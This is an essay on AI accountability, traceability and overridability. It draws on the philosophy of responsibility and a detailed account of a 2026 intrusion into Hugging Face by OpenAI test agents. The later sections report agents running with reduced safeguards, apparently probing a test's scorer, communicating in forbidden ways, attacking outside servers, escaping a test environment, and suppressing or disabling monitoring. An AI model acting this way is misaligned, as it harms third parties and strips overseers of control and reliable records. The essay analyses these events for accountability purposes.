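The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing why. For an applicant with data x and result y, the bank proves that it knows some P and r such that

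H(P ‖ r) = c and P(x) = y

The applicant can check the proof herself. She learns only that the rule the bank fixed in advance produces y for her data. If every applicant receives a proof against the same commitment, the bank cannot have used a harsher rule for some of them. Kroll and his co-authors call this procedural regularity, and suggest that a court or regulator could see the rule itself when the public could not.

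The proofs would be just as valid if the committed rule were "refuse anyone born abroad". They also don't establish whether the applicant's data were true, or who at the bank chose the rule. The method is much harder to apply to large models, because proving a calculation takes far more computing than doing it. Kroll and his co-authors therefore showed that the link between outcome and conduct can be a proof instead of an open file, not that accountability can do without the link. Their result removes one of the more common excuses for providing neither a proof nor an open file.

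### Blame without an alternative

Harry Frankfurt attacked the idea behind the control premise in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). In his example, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and will force him to do it if Jones shows any sign of deciding otherwise. Jones knows nothing of this and does it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done anything else, yet it seems right to hold him responsible.

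Some philosophers object that if the sign Black waits for is completely reliable, something must already have settled what Jones would do, and whether he is then responsible is the question in dispute. If the sign is unreliable, they argue, Jones could have decided otherwise. The debate has continued for half a century and remains unresolved.

Similarly, suppose a manager at the bank approves the scoring software to cut costs, although he knows it has not passed its tests. Unknown to him, the chief executive would have overruled any objection. The manager could not have prevented the launch, but a forum would be right to ask him why he approved it, and his answer would reflect badly on him.

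In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose work Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on, distinguish guiding an action from being able to do otherwise. They imagine Sally turning right in a driving-school car. Her instructor has a second set of controls and would have turned the car right if she had not. Sally cannot make the car go anywhere else, but she does steer it. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control and argue that it is enough for responsibility. If they are right, the people who build and launch an AI system can be responsible for what they do even if they cannot prevent the result.

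Overseers differ because they are usually blamed for doing nothing. In an example from Fischer and Ravizza, John sees a child drowning and decides not to bother helping. Unknown to him, sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. Fischer and Ravizza judge that John is responsible for failing to try to save the child, but not for failing to save the child. Frankfurt later denied that actions and omissions differ in this way, but the verdict on John is hard to reject.

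An overseer whose stop button is disconnected is in John's position. If she saw the agent emailing the wrong customers and went to lunch, her employer can blame her for going to lunch but cannot fairly blame her for the emails, because pressing the button would not have stopped them. The control premise therefore holds up best when used against the person appointed to watch the system, which is also how organisations most like to use it.

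### Blame for the launch

People can affect a running system only by overriding it, but they can also make choices about it before it runs. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we still blame him because he chose to drink and then to drive. Philosophers call this tracing, another sense of the word, and it applies easily to organisations. If a bank gives an agent authority to move money and builds no way to halt it, the missing override does not excuse the bank, which is also accountable for failing to build one.

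Manuel Vargas's *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) raises a difficulty for the idea that responsibility must trace back to an earlier choice. In his example, Jeff decides at fifteen to copy the obnoxious boys at school because they seem to do well with girls. He succeeds so thoroughly that, years later, he lays off employees with casual cruelty and sees nothing wrong in it. Most people blame Jeff, but no fifteen-year-old making that choice could have foreseen those layoffs.

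Many choices that shape AI systems have effects that could not have been foreseen. An engineer who cleaned an address database in 2021 could not have known that a bank would later train a model on it, or that the model would use a recent move to predict risk. If people can be blamed only for what they could have foreseen, the engineer may not be to blame for the model's predictions.

Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that responsibility does not require such exact foresight. Young Jeff could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly, even though he could not have foreseen the layoffs. Likewise, the bank need not have foreseen that its software would refuse this applicant for moving house. It could have foreseen that the software would wrongly refuse some people, and that those refusals would stand if nobody could override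 them.

This seems to me the right answer for deployers, but it depends on traceability. The more loosely a foreseeable harm is described, the more people foresaw it. Anyone who has released software could foresee that it would go wrong somehow, and blaming all of them would mean little. To tell a reckless launch from an ordinary one, a forum has to know what the organisation had been told, which tests it had run and what it decided to ignore. That information comes from records made before the launch. Traceability therefore matters more when nobody can stop the system, because the decision that fairly deserves the blame may be years old.

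### Doubts about the gap

Several philosophers think Matthias's gap does not exist. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding somebody responsible covers several practices, some of which remain available when nobody is culpable. For instance, people can still demand an explanation or expect someone to make amends.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) that harm from an autonomous machine leaves no gap in blame. Either the harm is an accident for which nobody deserves blame, or the blame belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think people should worry instead about a "control gap", where a machine is riskier than anyone should accept. Allocating blame better would not solve this, because it is a safety problem.

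John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but welcomes some of them. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers decisions in which every option wrongs somebody, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator. Handing some of these choices to a machine could spare people the burdens of making them and taking the blame, though Danaher acknowledges that this has drawbacks.

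The family of the patient who did not get the ventilator might accept that no doctor was to blame. They would presumably still want to know how the machine selected a patient, who decided to let it do so, and whether it had the right patient's notes. The hospital can answer these questions even if nobody did anything wrong. Accountability is therefore possible without blame, and the case for keeping records holds even if Danaher is right about blame.

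### Preconditions and useful means

A record or control is a strict precondition if accountability is impossible without it, and a useful means if it only makes accountability quicker, fairer or more accurate. Which one it is depends on what the forum is trying to do.

| What the forum wants to do | Evidence it needs | Control somebody must have |
|---|---|---|
| Order compensation without fault | The harm, and a probable link to the defendant's product | None |
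| Criticise an organisation for launching a system | What it knew and decided beforehand | Control over the launch |
| Blame an overseer for failing to stop a system | What she saw and did, and when | A working override, in time |
| Have the fault corrected | Which component and version went wrong | The power to change or withdraw the system now |

An override during operation is a strict precondition only for blaming the overseer. Every row requires some evidence, but the amount varies widely. Air Canada lost its case on the evidence of a copy of a chat and the name of the website's owner. Working out why a model refuses people who have moved house would require most of the chain of records from the refusal back to the training data.

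Arguments about blame tend to leave out the last row. Even if a court does not care whether anyone could have stopped the bank's software in March, it does care whether the bank can obey an order in June.

### Four cases

The cases already on record suggest that having both traceability and overridability may not be enough for accountability, even if both properties are often useful and sometimes necessary.

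| Case | Could investigators trace the outcome? | Could somebody override in time? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test car in Tempe | Yes | Yes, if the driver had watched the road | A court sentenced the driver, and the prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber |
| Ariane 5 | Yes, to a joint decision | No | An inquiry explained the loss, but no individual answered for it |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | At first, only the actions and not their source | Yes, on Hugging Face's own servers | For days, there was nobody to question |
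| Horizon, for a subpostmaster | No | No | The Post Office treated her as a debtor or a thief until the courts intervened |

The Tempe car was fairly traceable and overridable, yet prosecutors charged only the person in the driver's seat. Ariane had excellent records but could not be overridden, and its inquiry produced a better account than most. So accountability did not necessarily work better in cases where the system had both properties. What the forum chose to examine mattered at least as much.

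Horizon was traceable and alterable for Fujitsu, which held the audit data and could change branch accounts, but it was neither for the subpostmasters. Whether a system has these properties depends on who holds its records and controls, and the worst case is when someone who holds neither is blamed.

### Stopping an intruder without a name

The Hugging Face intrusion is the clearest case for separating traceability from overridability. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a weekend attack by an autonomous system of AI agents. The company fixed the weakness that had let the agents in, removed them, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

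None of this required Hugging Face to know who was behind the intrusion. The intruders were on its machines, and it had the right and the means to remove them. It also had a good record of their actions in a log of more than 17,000 events, which it analysed with AI tools in hours instead of days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used a model it could run on its own computers.

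The log could not show whose agents they were, and Hugging Face did not know which model was driving them. It reported the incident to law enforcement, but the police had nobody to question. In the terms of the earlier audit framework, the record covered the agents' actions well but contained nothing about who was responsible for them.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were the source of the Hugging Face intrusion. The company had been testing the models' hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had intentionally reduced their safeguards for the test. According to Perez, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents four days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

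In the meantime, the agents had been only partly stopped. Hugging Face could expel them from its own servers, but it had no power over the computers on which they ran. Only OpenAI could halt them there, and it later deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. Anyone else who wanted to shut the agents down would first have had to find out where they were running. An override that stops a system where it runs therefore usually requires tracing, while one that only blocks it from particular servers may not.

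Even the explanation changed as investigators read more of the records. OpenAI first wrote that the models were fixated on finding the solution to a test. Perez cites a later independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's automated scorer worked. About 1,200 agents had taken part in forbidden communication with each other, including the 700 that joined the attack. A forum that closed its inquiry in July would have identified the right company but accepted the wrong explanation for what the agents did.

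To its credit, OpenAI supplied the missing link after its security team noticed the unusual activity internally. Accountability for the best-documented agent attack so far therefore depended on the actor coming forward, which a criminal group running similar agents would have had no reason to do.

### Recording the override

An override also changes the evidence. Nian and colleagues write that "a human override still needs provenance." An unrecorded override makes an otherwise complete log misleading.

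Suppose the bank's software handles 1,000 applications and wrongly refuses 50 sound ones. Officers reverse 30 of those refusals but also refuse 10 sound applicants whom the software had approved. The bank ends the month with 30 wrongful refusals, 20 that the officers left in place and 10 that they added. If the log contains only final decisions, an auditor will conclude that the software made 30 mistakes rather than 50. The provider will look better than it should, and nobody will be able to credit the officers for their corrections or question them about their errors.

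The log needs to include the software's original result next to the final one, with the name and authority of whoever changed it, the time and the reason. It should also record when a warning appeared and nobody acted. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the overseer considered the case and let the result stand or never looked at it.

People can also use an override to do harm. A loan officer could approve loans for her friends, and Fujitsu's staff could alter a subpostmaster's accounts so that the changes looked like her own. Someone who stops a system may also have to justify doing so, particularly if a hospital was relying on it. The person with the override is an actor like any other, so they should not be able to alter the record.

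Monitoring should also be out of the system's reach. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that can do this interferes with both overridability and traceability, because the overseer is not alerted to step in and the forum does not learn why she didn't.

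### A forum with power

By late July, the intrusion had been traced, the agents were switched off and OpenAI had admitted that they were its own, but nobody outside the company had yet made it explain itself. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident, but may not require reports of similar ones in future. A voluntary report is useful, but the company decides what goes into it.

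Several forums soon opened inquiries. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and several individual states. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues worry that talk of "rogue" agents will direct these bodies' attention to what the models did, when what matters is how managers set up the test and what they decided during it. An investigation that treats the agents as the culprits would give OpenAI a defence. AB 316 forbids that defence in a Californian damages claim, but no law stops an investigator from reasoning the same way.

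The Senate inquiry did cover management. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after staff detected the behaviour. If testing did continue, having a working way to stop the model makes OpenAI's position worse. Axios reports that, a day before the announcement, OpenAI had described pausing another unreleased model that had escaped its test environment. If that escape came first, OpenAI will also find it hard to argue that the later one was unforeseeable.

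A public-interest law group sued OpenAI in September. Its position is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena the next day and sued as well on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the community shares.

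According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. If the allegation is right, the company could trace far more incidents than it had disclosed, and its records did little for accountability until investigators used a subpoena to compel answers.

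OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports since July. The court has not yet ruled on the dispute.

Bonta seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but the court could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger figure. He also wants the company to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and seeks binding orders to change its practices. Those orders would be a kind of override, directed at the company instead of its agents.
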